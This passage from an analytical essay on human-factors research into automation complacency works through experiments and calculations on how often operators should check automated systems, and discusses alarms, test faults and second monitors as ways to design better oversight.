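The *Royal Majesty*'s bridge had several design faults. The GPS receiver stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat, so its codes were out of sight and its one-second chirp was easy to miss. The receiver had a connection for a louder external alarm, but the installer had not used it. The receiver marked its data as invalid when it switched to dead reckoning, but the autopilot's manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to read that mark. The NTSB concluded that a connected alarm would have alerted the officers shortly after they left Bermuda.

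Three officers missed the same codes. If carelessness alone gave each officer a one-in-ten chance of overlooking them for a whole voyage, and the officers were independent, all three would do so only one time in a thousand. A shared cause is more likely. The officers had the same display, the same experience of loud alarms, and shared habits. The second officer had learned the bridge system in three weeks on the job, two with the navigator and one with the chief officer, with no checklist or exam.

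None of this excuses a false report to the master about a buoy. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed the officers for relying too much on automation and the second officer for failing to act on several cues, but it also cited the cruise line's inadequate training and deficiencies in the bridge system and its procedures. Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II* argued that the analysis had stressed "automation to the virtual exclusion of basics". That seems overstated, since the NTSB criticised the officers at length for failing to identify buoys, use the depth sounder or respond to the lookouts.

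Under Moray's definition, an operator can be complacent without being to blame. An operator may look at a channel less often than the optimum because of laziness, but also because of poor training or a misleading run of good results. The design can also change the optimum. If an officer has to leave the console to see a receiver, each look takes more time and effort, and the optimal rate of looking may fall. An officer who then looks less often may be monitoring as well as the layout allows, and moving the receiver would do more good than telling the officer to be vigilant.

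## Measured monitoring compared with an optimum

Moving a display helps an officer who already checks it as often as the layout allows, but may do little for one who checks it too rarely. To tell the two apart, investigators need a record of the officer's looks at the display and a standard to compare it with. The first experiments on complacency had neither, so researchers counted the failures that people detected and inferred from that how well they had been watching.

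### Experiments that counted detections

In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people did three tasks at once in the NASA flight simulation. They kept the drifting target inside its rectangle, kept the fuel tanks level, and watched for failures of the automatic system that corrected the gauges. The system's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched every ten minutes between 87.5 and 56.25 per cent for others. The first group detected 33 per cent of the failures, and the second detected 82 per cent. When people had only the gauges to watch, they detected nearly all the failures, whether or not the reliability varied.

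The faults were therefore easy enough to see, and people could catch most of them while doing the other two tasks. Something about constant reliability changed how people watched, but a detection rate can't show what it was. The table gives three kinds of monitoring that would each produce the observed rates, assuming a fault lasts ten seconds.

| How the person monitors the faulty gauge | To detect 33% | To detect 82% |
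|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced looks that always reveal the fault | One look every 30 seconds | One look every 12 seconds |
| Randomly timed looks that always reveal the fault | One look every 25 seconds on average | One look every 6 seconds on average |
| A look every 5 seconds, with an independent chance of noticing | 18% chance per look | 58% chance per look |

The person described in the last row looks equally often in both cases. If that happened, the people with constant reliability were not looking too rarely.

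In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once, and about half the people who were doing several tasks noticed. A single failure is closer to real work, where an operator may see one serious failure in a career, but it yields only one yes-or-no result per person. Half the people may have watched well and the other half badly, or everyone may have had an even chance of noticing.

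Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, measured the eye movements of experienced air traffic controllers. The controllers used an aid that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses, and the experimenters had it fail to flag a conflict. Controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less than those who caught it. This is better evidence of a difference in looking than any detection rate, although part of the difference may have arisen because controllers who noticed something odd kept looking at it. The comparison also has no optimum for how much controllers should look at the radar, so those who caught the conflict might have looked at it more than their other duties warranted.

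### Calculating an optimum for the simulated flight

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson repeated the 1993 experiment with an eye tracker, then worked out how often the participants should have looked. They describe the calculation in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004).

Bagheri and Jamieson's 24 participants each completed four half-hour sessions, divided into twelve ten-minute blocks. Of the four groups, one had automation that corrected 87.5 per cent of malfunctions throughout, and another had automation that corrected 56.25 per cent. For the remaining two, the automation alternated between those levels, starting high for one group and low for the other. The tracker recorded each person's gaze thirty times a second, and Bagheri and Jamieson sorted the readings by area of the screen: the gauges, the target and the fuel display.

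The model has three unknowns, the looks per second that go to the gauges (x), the target (y) and the fuel display (z). Each look takes one second, so x + y + z can't exceed 1. Each task also has a cost between 0 and 1:

- For the gauges, it is the share of automation failures that the person misses.
- For the target, it is the share of time that the target spends outside the rectangle.
- For the fuel, it is the share of time that the level is outside the range of 2,000 to 3,000 gallons.

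The optimum is the set of looking rates that minimizes the sum of the three costs. Bagheri and Jamieson weighted the costs equally because they had told participants the tasks were equally important.

To use the model, they needed to know how quickly each cost falls as a person looks more often. They assumed an S-shaped curve that starts at 1 for someone who never looks, stays almost flat at very low rates, drops, and flattens again near 0. They fitted the curve to results from pilot tests in which people looked at one area for a second at a time, paced by a metronome. Five people did the target task and three did the fuel task. The fuel results varied widely because a person who sets the pumps cleverly can leave the tanks alone for longer.

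| Area | Looks per second, reliable automation | Looks per second, unreliable automation | Approximate time between looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauges | 0.232 | 0.228 | 4.3 seconds |
| Target | 0.651 | 0.654 | 1.5 seconds |
| Fuel display | 0.117 | 0.118 | 8.5 seconds |

The optimum includes about 2.3 looks at the gauges in each ten-second fault window, whereas one would be enough if every look revealed any fault. This suggests that people in the pilot tests sometimes looked at the gauges for a second without finding the fault, although the shape of the assumed curve may also have raised the optimal number of looks. The pilot tests partly address the concern that a person can read only one of the four gauges at a time, because the measured misses should already include any caused by difficulty finding the faulty gauge.

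The schedule is a little optimistic. If an operator looked at the target for one second every 1.5 seconds, the half-second gaps would be too short for a one-second look at anything else. A real operator would have to space the looks unevenly and would probably control the target slightly worse than the curve predicts. People also have to glance down at the keyboard, which the model does not include. For that reason Bagheri and Jamieson treated the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies and did not expect anyone to achieve it.

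Bagheri and Jamieson also acknowledged that people don't look at regular intervals. A person should check the fuel more often as it nears a limit. They thought a model like Carbonell's would have captured this better but would have been much more complex.

### What the participants did

As in 1993, people with constant, highly reliable automation detected the fewest failures. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at the gauges significantly less often than the other groups. When Bagheri and Jamieson put each person's looking rates into the model, this group had the highest overall cost, and almost all of the difference came from the gauges.

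Overall cost was significantly higher than the optimum in three of the four groups, all except the one whose automation alternated between low and high reliability, starting low. People in every group tended to look at the target too little and at the fuel display too much. On the gauges alone, the constant high-reliability group differed significantly from the optimum, but the two groups with varying reliability did not. These comparisons are less certain than they appear, because the same people must have been counted several times. The comparison for the constant high-reliability group used 46 observations, but the whole experiment had only 24 people across the four groups.

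The group's rate of looking at the gauges became less efficient over the first three blocks and then began to improve. By the eighth block it was about as efficient as the other groups' and was moving toward the optimum. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, because other researchers expect complacency to grow the longer people work with reliable automation.

That reasoning depends on what complacency means. On Moray's definition, people are complacent whenever they look less often than the optimum, regardless of how they behave later. By this model's standard, the group was complacent about the gauges in the early blocks and gradually stopped being so. The rise over the first three blocks fits the expected pattern, though it did not last.

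The later blocks are harder to explain, because the group's detection rate stayed significantly below the others' even after its looking rate had caught up. The participants may have left long gaps between looks, which an average rate would hide. Seven looks at the gauges every half minute is close to the optimum. But if those looks come in a burst, alternating with one-second looks at the target, the gauges then go unwatched for about 18 seconds, and 27 per cent of ten-second faults fall entirely within that gap. The participants may also have looked at a faulty gauge without noticing the fault, perhaps because they expected the gauge to be normal. The tracker recorded only that they were looking at the gauge area, so it can't separate these explanations.

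Chance may also have affected the result. Reliable automation left two failures per block for each person to detect. If the groups were of equal size, this one had six people, who faced only twelve failures in total per block, so a few lucky or unlucky looks could have changed the group's detection rate a lot.

### Enough time to catch nearly every failure

A person who monitored at the optimal rate would have caught nearly every failure while keeping the aircraft and the fuel almost always within limits. Limited capacity alone therefore doesn't explain the misses. Bagheri and Jamieson even asked why anyone would automate this task, since a person monitoring at that rate could have caught almost all the malfunctions by hand.

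Looking at the gauges less also brought the constant high-reliability group no measurable benefit on its other tasks. Automation reliability had no significant effect on how well people controlled the target or the fuel, as it should have if the group was missing a few gauge failures in exchange for better flying. With so few people, a small improvement could have gone undetected, and the group may have valued the chance to rest, which the model doesn't count. Still, limited attention would be a more convincing explanation for the missed failures if there were evidence that the group used the attention it saved for something useful.

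This makes these particular participants harder to defend, but it doesn't undermine Moray's general argument that a good monitor can miss a fault. In this simulation, a very good monitor would rarely have missed one, and the only way to find that out was to calculate the optimum, as Moray had asked.

### The share of failures or the number

Bagheri and Jamieson measured loss as the share of failures missed, so the optimal rate for monitoring the gauges was almost the same for both kinds of automation. An operator who wants to limit the number of misses has a different optimal rate.

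Suppose that looks come at random times and always reveal a visible fault, and that a second spent on the other tasks is always worth the same. The operator should add looks at the gauges until one more would prevent too little loss to be worthwhile. The loss that an extra look prevents is proportional to N exp(−λT), where N is the number of failures in a block and λT is the number of looks per fault window. At the optimum, this quantity must be equal for both kinds of automation:

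7 exp(−λ₁T) = 2 exp(−λ₂T), so λ₁T − λ₂T = ln(7/2) ≈ 1.25.

If seven failures justify 2.3 looks per window, two failures justify only about 1.1, so the operator should look every 9.3 seconds when the automation is reliable and every 4.3 seconds when it is unreliable.

| Automation | Failures per block | Seconds between looks | Share missed | Number missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable | 7 | 4.3 | 10% | 0.7 |
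| Reliable | 2 | 9.3 | 34% | 0.7 |

The operator misses the same number of failures in both cases, but an experimenter who compared detection rates would see a drop from 90 to 66 per cent and might well call it complacency. It would be complacency by Bagheri and Jamieson's standard, but the operator is monitoring optimally in both cases by this one.

The participants could reasonably have judged their performance by either the share of failures they missed or the number. They knew that the three tasks were equally important, but both standards are consistent with that. Using the number would justify some of the gap between the groups, but on these assumptions it would not justify a detection rate as low as the 33 per cent that Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993.

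Bagheri and Jamieson also speculated that less reliable automation might be better, since it would reward people more often for looking. The additional failures make this less attractive. If the change raised the number of failures from two to seven and the detection rate from a third to four fifths, the operator would miss about 1.4 failures instead of 1.3, and would have to correct more than five by hand instead of fewer than one.

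### Checking an automated diagnosis

It seems easier to set a standard for checking a diagnosis than for how often to look at a gauge, because certain readings are needed to confirm a diagnosis. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) applied such a standard to 24 people who ran the simulated spacecraft life-support system that Reichenbach and colleagues later used. They used a log of mouse clicks to identify exactly which readings each person had looked up. People checked less than they needed to, and those who checked least were more likely to follow a false diagnosis. People who had met failures of the aid during training checked more.

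*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports a companion experiment and describes the measure in detail. For each fault, the experimenters listed the readings a person needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. They called this list a "normative model" and cited Moray for the idea. The verification score is the share of the listed readings that the person looked up before ordering a repair. A score of 1 is perfect verification, and anything lower counts as some degree of complacency.

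The researchers trained 24 engineering students, excluded one who didn't follow the procedure, and warned them all that the diagnostic aid could fail. For half of them, the aid missed two of the ten faults during training. In the 100-minute test, 14 faults occurred. The aid diagnosed the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth. The students also had to write down a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

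On average, the students looked up 60 per cent of the readings they needed. At the last fault, 74 per cent of them followed the wrong diagnosis. Those who rejected it had averaged 89 per cent on the first nine faults, compared with 49 per cent for those who followed it. About a fifth of those who followed it had looked up every relevant reading, so looking up the readings did not guarantee that a student understood them.

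The students also had to watch for faults that the aid missed. Those who had seen it miss faults in training requested 19 readings a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for the others. The first time the aid missed a fault in the test, 18 per cent of the first group also missed it, compared with 80 per cent of the others.

The extra requests can't account for a difference that large. If 14 requests a minute led to 80 per cent misses and each request had the same chance of revealing the fault, 19 a minute would have reduced misses only to about 74 per cent. The students who had seen the aid fail may have requested more useful readings, or been quicker to suspect a fault when a reading looked odd. Bahner and colleagues also found that the students who caught this fault had not sampled significantly more than those who missed it. The groups were small, but the result is a reason not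 to treat the number of looks as a measure of how well someone monitors.

### Is complete verification the right standard?

Complete verification has some appeal as a standard because it can be applied without knowing a bandwidth or guessing how serious a miss would be. The experimenters had also told the students to check, each check took a mouse click, and the students who skipped readings were more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis.

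But complete verification is the best policy only for someone who wants to avoid wrong diagnoses at any price. A cost-based optimum includes the price of checking. Looking up a reading is worthwhile if

p × d × L > c,

where p is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, d is the chance that this reading will expose the error, L is the loss from acting on a wrong diagnosis, and c is the cost of looking.

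Before the fourteenth fault, the students who had seen no failures in training had seen the aid make 21 correct diagnoses and no wrong ones. A common rule of thumb for someone with no other information puts the chance of an error next time at 1 in 23, or about 4 per cent. Suppose that a diagnosis needs three readings, each taking five seconds to look up and understand. The first would expose 70 per cent of wrong diagnoses, the second another 20 per cent, and the third the last 10 per cent. (These figures are invented.)

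| Reading | Share of wrong diagnoses it would expose | Worth checking if a wrong diagnosis costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 2.7 minutes |
| Second | 20% | 9.6 minutes |
| Third | 10% | 19 minutes |

If a student would lose the equivalent of five minutes' work by acting on a wrong diagnosis, the student should check only the first reading. That student would be monitoring optimally with a verification score of 33 per cent. In the simulation, a correct repair produced a success message after 60 seconds, so a student who had ordered the wrong repair could find out fairly soon. On a real spacecraft, the loss might be so great that the benefit of making all three checks would far exceed the effort.

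The warning that the aid could fail should have raised the students' estimate of p. A student who skips readings is also disobeying the experimenters' instruction to check them. But disobeying an instruction is different from weighing trade-offs badly, and pilots and control-room staff often don't have time to follow all their instructions.

Some of the results look like sensible adjustment, because students responded to the particular function that had failed. Those who had seen the aid miss faults became more watchful for missed faults but did not check its diagnoses more thoroughly. In an earlier experiment by the same group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked diagnoses more thoroughly but did not sample more in quiet periods. However, if people reduce their checks as evidence of reliability builds up, the students should have checked less by the ninth fault than by the third,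 and Bahner and colleagues found no such decline.

The evidence therefore shows that people checked less than they were told to, and that this made them more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Their strategy may still have been rational. To rule that out, researchers would have to set a penalty for each check and each wrong repair, calculate how much checking those penalties justify, and see whether people checked less than that.

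### Automation that gets worse without warning

In the experiments described so far, people had to catch individual failures. An operator may also need to notice that a system has become less reliable. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (Tan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses how large a decline has to be before people report it.

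Sixty people inspected images of smartphone screens for scratches with the help of an automated aid. In each of twelve scenarios, they first worked through at least 60 images to learn how reliable the aid was, and then through 100 more. The aid's reliability started at 75 or 90 per cent, then either stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points without announcement. The participants verified the aid's individual outputs and pressed a "Failure" button when they first judged that its reliability had fallen permanently.

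Tan and colleagues defined the detection threshold as the loss of reliability at which half of people would have reported a failure by a given point. After 40 images the threshold was about 10 percentage points, whether the aid started at 75 or 90 per cent reliability. After 100 images it had dropped to 2.5 points for the 75 per cent aid and 4.6 points for the 90 per cent aid. Their thresholds after 20 images, 18 and 16 points, are extrapolations, since the largest loss they tested was 10 points. They suggest that people who are used to a very reliable aid demand stronger evidence of a failure and are more inclined to attribute its early errors to chance.

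People also reported failures when nothing had changed, so a low threshold does not necessarily indicate good monitoring. In the fitted model, a typical participant had a 31 per cent chance of making such a false report within 100 images when the aid started at 75 per cent, and a 9 per cent chance when it started at 90 per cent.

Tan and colleagues did not compare their participants with an optimum, but an observer who counts errors can serve as one. This observer knows the aid's original reliability, recognises every error it makes, and reports a failure if it makes too many across the 100 images. In the table, the observer reports a failure at 15 or more errors if the aid started at 90 per cent reliability, and at 28 or more if it started at 75 per cent. With these limits, the observer makes about as many false reports as the typical participant.

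| Starting reliability | Reliability lost | Typical participant reports a failure | Observer who counts errors reports a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | None | 9% | 7% |
| 90% | 5 points | 55% | 54% |
| 90% | 10 points | 94% | 92% |
| 75% | None | 31% | 28% |
| 75% | 5 points | 68% | 70% |
| 75% | 10 points | 91% | 94% |

The typical participant did about as well as the observer who counted. When an aid's reliability dropped from 90 to 85 per cent, the participant failed to report the drop nearly half the time. So did the observer who counted, because 100 images often don't contain enough extra errors to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A person can therefore attend to every output and still have good reason not to report a real decline.

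The count assumes that errors occurred at random. If the experimenters fixed the number of errors in each scenario, counting would be more reliable, and the participants would compare less well with it. Individual participants also differed widely from the typical one. With the aid that stayed at 75 per cent, someone one standard deviation more ready to report than average had about a 75 per cent chance of making a false report, while someone one standard deviation less ready had about a 6 per cent chance.

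These participants had been told to look for a decline and had no second task to distract them. An operator who checks only one output in ten would need about 1,000 outputs to gather the same evidence.

### Could operators have learned the optimum?

Bagheri and Jamieson knew how many failures had occurred and how the number of missed failures fell as people looked more often, but the participants knew neither. A failure they missed disappeared after ten seconds and nobody told them, so they knew only about the failures they caught. Someone who caught one failure in a block could not tell whether there had been a second.

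Participants could in principle have experimented by looking more often for a while and checking whether they caught more failures. Suppose a participant wants to know whether a higher looking rate raises detection from 50 to 80 per cent. With unreliable automation and seven failures in a block, the average number caught would rise from 3.5 to 5.6. With reliable automation and two failures in a block, it would rise from 1 to 1.6, which is much harder to distinguish from luck. To find a difference of about two standard errors, the participant would need roughly three blocks at each looking rate with the unreliable system and nine at each with the reliable one. The experiment had twelve blocks, which was enough for the six needed with unreliable automation but not for the eighteen needed with reliable automation.

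Reliable automation also gives people less encouragement to look. Bagheri and Jamieson cite Jerison and Wing's (1963) argument that detecting a signal rewards looking and makes a person more likely to look again. People who check a reliable system usually find nothing, and a miss that leaves no trace doesn't lead them to check more often.

The manual tasks, by contrast, gave immediate feedback, since participants could see the target leave the rectangle or the fuel drop below its limit. This may explain why they looked at the fuel display more than the optimum required. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, though, because they looked at the target less than the optimum required. They may have followed the target's movement with peripheral vision.

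It is not clear why the constant high-reliability group began looking at the gauges more often without being told about its misses. Practice at the manual tasks may have freed some time.

In the life-support simulation, an overlooked fault kept pushing the cabin's atmosphere away from normal, so a student who had missed it was likely to find out. Among students who had seen no failures in training, the share who missed an overlooked fault fell from 80 per cent the first time to 22 per cent the second. After a single failure, they had learned most of what the other group had learned in training.

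This qualifies the conclusion in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that both experts and novices show complacency and that simple practice can't overcome it. Practice can hardly teach people how often to look if they don't find out what they missed. Bagheri and Jamieson could have told participants after every block how many failures they had missed. If participants had still looked too rarely, despite having time to spare and gaining nothing on the other tasks, the case for calling them complacent would have been much stronger.

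## Designing oversight within limited attention

Feedback about missed faults helps an operator who has time to look more often. An operator who already uses every available look can check one channel more only by checking another less, so the designer has to change the task instead. The designer can start with the four variables in the miss formulas: how long the operator has to catch a fault, how long each look takes, how many channels need looks, and how likely a look is to reveal a fault. The designer can also add an alarm, a second person, or a machine that corrects the fault automatically.

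Take the operator from the earlier example who has twenty gauges, one-second looks and ten-second fault windows, and who misses half of all faults.

### Giving the operator more time

If the fault window were twenty seconds instead of ten, this operator would catch every fault without looking any more often.

An indicator that stays lit after a brief fault is a simple way to lengthen the window for noticing it. If a pointer jumps for four seconds and the operator looks every ten, the operator misses 60 per cent of the jumps. A lamp that comes on with the jump and stays on until someone resets it would cut that to zero, provided the operator always notices the lamp and can still act on the fault. If the jump means that a pump will be wrecked in six seconds, the lamp extends the useful window only from four seconds to six, however long it stays lit. Resetting lamps is also extra work, and a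 lamp that is already lit can't signal a second fault on the same channel.

A predictive display gives the operator more time to respond. Suppose a tank overflows ten seconds after its level passes a limit. A display that projects the current trend and warns thirty seconds before the limit gives the operator forty seconds. But trends change, so some warnings will be for overflows that wouldn't have happened. Bainbridge suggested showing target values next to the actual ones, and having the automatic controller report unusual movements so that it doesn't hide a developing failure. But she noted that if a computer can work out the target values, it can also do the monitoring.

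Engineers can also make a process fail slowly, for instance by fitting a bigger tank, or make it stop in a safe state. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, which rules out an aircraft in flight. But she argued that the automation itself should "fail obviously" rather than degrade gradually. A slow failure gives operators more time only if they can see it, and a slow decline in the automation is hard to see, as Tan and colleagues found with an aid that lost five percentage points of reliability.

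An operator has to notice a fault early enough to correct it before it causes damage. If damage follows thirty seconds after the fault appears and the correction takes twenty, the operator has ten seconds to notice it. Bainbridge thought that operators could sometimes gain time with a manual response they had practised until it was automatic. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and works only for kinds of failure that somebody has foreseen.

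### Fewer and shorter looks

A display that combines several values can let an operator check them all in one look. A simple version mounts the dials so that the pointers line up when readings are normal, and a stray pointer breaks the line. Another version plots the values along the spokes of a wheel and joins the points, so that normal readings form a regular polygon.

Suppose the designer turns the twenty gauges into five polygons of four values each, and a look at a polygon takes 1.5 seconds. The operator can check all five in 7.5 seconds, and so looks at each polygon at least once in any ten-second window. If every look reveals a fault, the operator misses none. If the polygons are harder to read and a look reveals a fault only 80 per cent of the time, the operator misses about 15 per cent, which is still much better than missing half.

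Christopher Wickens and Melody Carswell argued in 1995 that combined displays help most when a person has to combine the values, and can get in the way when the person needs just one. An operator who sees a dented polygon may need a second look to find out which pump is failing. Combined displays also usually depend on a computer. Bainbridge worried about operators who are highly practised with such displays and then lose them in an emergency. She passed on a suggestion to wire the main readings directly and use software displays for the detail.

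### Making each look more likely to succeed

The small codes on the *Royal Majesty*'s GPS receiver were visible for 33 hours, so more time or more looks would hardly have helped. Larger, brighter or more central codes might have. But making one fault more conspicuous makes the others a little less so. A red light stands out on a dark panel but not among thirty other red lights, and Bainbridge warned that a proliferation of flashing lights would confuse operators.

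Designers can also insert test faults. Airport X-ray machines do this with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real bag and afterwards notifies the screener that it was a test. People miss targets partly because targets are rare, and the tests make them less rare.

In the earlier bell-curve example, where one look in a hundred falls on a fault, the observer misses 51 per cent of the faults they look at. If test faults raise that proportion to one in ten, and the observer can't tell them from real ones, an observer using the best threshold for that mixture misses 22 per cent, but false alarms rise from 0.1 to 1.3 per cent of normal readings.

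People seem to shift their threshold in this way. In experiments that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers searched for rare targets, with occasional short bursts in which targets were common and the computer flagged their mistakes. The volunteers kept a more lenient threshold through the long stretches in between, when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

Test faults also let the designer estimate how often an operator misses faults, because the designer knows how many there were. Accident investigators usually lack that count. If an operator misses 20 out of 100 test faults, the true miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between 13 and 29 per cent. This estimate may not apply to faults that look different from the test faults.

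Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to fight boredom by making the computer fail more often, because the operator would stop trusting it. She cited a study in which performance was worse with a computer aid, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to the workload. Test images largely avoid this problem, because the automation works as well as before and the screener soon learns which threats were tests. Tests would need more care in a control room than on an X-ray machine, because a false reading placed over a live gauge could hide a real fault.

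### Who notices when the alarm fails?

With a good alarm, the operator doesn't need to look at a channel until the alarm sounds. Bainbridge wanted alarms for rare and urgent faults, and was prepared to go as far as "alarms on alarms".

A silent alarm may mean that everything is normal or that the alarm is broken, and an operator who has heard nothing for a year has little reason to check which. A second device can monitor the alarm, for example by keeping a lamp lit as long as the alarm sends a regular signal. But then someone has to notice when the lamp goes out. This gives the operator one more channel to watch, and an unlit lamp is easy to miss.

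Regular testing limits how long a broken alarm goes unnoticed. Suppose an alarm breaks once in five years on average and nobody notices until the next test. With monthly tests, it is out of action for about half a month in every five years, or 0.8 per cent of the time, compared with about 9 per cent with yearly tests. An alarm that someone has switched off also gives no warning, as with the *Royal Majesty*'s depth alarm at its harbour setting.

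A working alarm can also fail to detect a particular fault. In *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, a report to NASA, Linda Skitka compared students who flew a simulation with and without an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 per cent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 per cent). When the aid recommended the wrong response, students followed it in about four of six cases, although they knew that their instruments were always right.

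Even so, the students with the aid did better overall, with 89 correct responses out of 100 compared with 84. They also underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94.

### How good does an alarm have to be?

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested four versions of an alarm in the NASA flight task. A red light above the gauges told the operator that one of them was faulty, but not which. It never gave a false alarm, but it detected only 68.75, 75, 87.5 or 93.75 per cent of the faults, depending on the group. The experimenters told these groups that the alarm was imperfect, but not how imperfect. A fifth group had no alarm. The 65 students each completed three ten-minute blocks, with 16 ten-second faults per block.

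People without an alarm detected 73 per cent of the faults, and every group with an alarm did better. The third column of the table gives the detection rate expected if people with an alarm had watched the gauges as well as those without one. It assumes that a fault went unnoticed only when both the alarm and the person missed it, and that their misses were independent. The last column estimates how many of the unannounced faults people caught, assuming they caught all the announced ones.

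| Faults the alarm detected | Faults person and alarm detected together | Expected if people had watched as well as without an alarm | Unannounced faults that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 90.7% | 91.6% | 70% |
| 75% | 92.5% | 93.3% | 70% |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 96.7% | 46% |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 98.3% | 33% |

With the two poorer alarms, people apparently watched the gauges nearly as well as they would have without one. With the two better alarms, they watched much less well, which cancelled most of the benefit of having a better alarm. The differences between the four alarm groups were not statistically significant. The result for the best alarm is especially uncertain because that alarm left each person only three faults to find in half an hour.

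Eye tracking showed that students with the poorest alarm looked at the gauges more and more as the session went on, much like students with no alarm. In the first block they had kept the aircraft on target better than any other group, but by the third their tracking error had risen by 8 per cent, while every other group's had fallen. By then, all five groups were flying about equally well.

Onnasch and colleagues chose their two lowest reliability levels to fall on either side of a proposed threshold of about 70 per cent, below which an aid is worse than no aid. Wickens and Stephen Dixon had estimated that threshold in 2007 by pooling earlier experiments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 65 to 75 per cent. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, described that analysis as informal and did a stricter one of 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration.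 They put the threshold at 65 per cent, with an interval of 39 to 72 per cent. The low end of that interval means that an aid that is wrong more often than it is right might still do no harm. The alarm with 68.75 per cent reliability falls inside both intervals, and it clearly improved detection.

The percentage also depends on what one counts. Onnasch and colleagues defined reliability as the share of faults that the alarm announced. Rein and colleagues counted all correct outputs, including when an aid rightly stays silent. They applied their threshold to software that warns air traffic controllers of conflicts up to twenty minutes ahead. The software passed easily when they counted many aircraft pairs that it had rightly ignored, and failed when they counted none.

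Suppose one reading in a thousand indicates a fault, and an alarm detects 95 per cent of faults and stays silent on 95 per cent of normal readings. Then 98 per cent of its alarms are false, even though its 95 per cent reliability is far above any proposed threshold.

### Missed alarms and false alarms

An alarm can miss real faults or sound when there are none, and changing its sensitivity reduces one error but increases the other. Researchers follow the psychologist Joachim Meyer in distinguishing reliance, which means assuming that all is well while the alarm is silent, from compliance, which means responding when it sounds. Missed faults mainly reduce reliance, so operators go back to checking the gauges. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, so operators respond late or eventually not at all.

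Designers usually prefer false alarms to missed faults, because a missed fault tends to do more harm. False alarms can also demand less of operators' attention, since an operator who expects them has to check only when the alarm sounds, while one who expects misses has to keep watching all the time. Onnasch and colleagues describe an earlier experiment on controlling unmanned aircraft in which people paid more attention to the task with an alarm that missed 40 per cent of events than with no alarm, but did worse at it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), a ratio of four false alarms to each missed event improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

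That ratio can't be a general rule. If real faults are very rare, even a small false alarm rate per reading produces far more than four false alarms for each missed fault. Rein and colleagues reported that air traffic controllers generally considered their conflict software too prone to false alarms, and saw a risk that putting it on the main radar screen would distract the controllers.

### Adding a second monitor

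Two people who each miss 20 per cent of faults will together miss 4 per cent (0.2 × 0.2) if their misses are independent, and 20 per cent if they always miss the same faults. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, they will together miss 12 per cent.

Two people's misses are correlated whenever the same thing hides a fault from both of them, such as a poor display or a shared belief that the automation is working. On the *Royal Majesty*, for example, all three watch officers missed the same codes.

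*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) compared two-person crews with people working alone. The crews were just as likely to miss events that the automation failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about these errors made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions, but not less likely to miss events. Kathleen Mosier and colleagues repeated the comparison with professional pilots in 2001 and again found no benefit from a second crew member.

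If a person working alone misses 41 per cent of unannounced events, as in Skitka's earlier study, two people working independently should together miss about 17 per cent. For the pair to do no better than one person, they must either miss exactly the same events or each miss more than they would alone. If their misses were still independent, each would have to miss 64 per cent.

People tend to make less effort when they share a task, which psychologists call social loafing. Bibb Latané, Kipling Williams and Stephen Harkins (1979) asked students to shout as loudly as they could. Students who believed one other person was shouting with them made 82 per cent as much noise as they did alone, and those who believed five others were shouting made 74 per cent. They were in fact shouting alone, so poor coordination can't explain the difference. In a 2023 experiment by Dietlind Cymek, Anna Truckenbrodt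 and Linda Onnasch, people inspected circuit boards for defects. Late in the task, those who worked alone found 4.2 defects on average, while those who followed a robot that had already checked the boards found 3.3. Both groups spent about the same time inspecting, so those who followed the robot may have been looking less attentively.

People can combine their judgements well under some conditions. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports that people used an automated aid very inefficiently when deciding whether a signal was present, and that pairs working together did substantially better. That task involved one judgement at a time, with no channels left unwatched, so the finding is more relevant to cases where both people have already looked.

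A second person often helps more by taking over some of the channels than by watching all of them. If two people independently rotate through all twenty gauges, each misses half the faults and together they miss a quarter. If each takes ten gauges instead, they miss none, as long as looking at a faulty gauge always reveals the fault. Dividing the gauges also makes clear who is responsible for each one. But nobody covers for a person who becomes distracted, so a few critical channels may warrant a second person with a different source of information.

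### Returning work to the operator

Adaptive allocation moves a task between the person and the machine as conditions change. In one form, the machine returns the task to the person at intervals, which gives them a reason to look at the relevant gauges again.

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this with the NASA flight task in 1996. Some people monitoring the automated gauges controlled them by hand for ten minutes, then went back to monitoring. They then detected significantly more automation failures than people whose gauges stayed automated throughout. It made no clear difference whether everyone took over at a fixed time or only those who had been monitoring badly.

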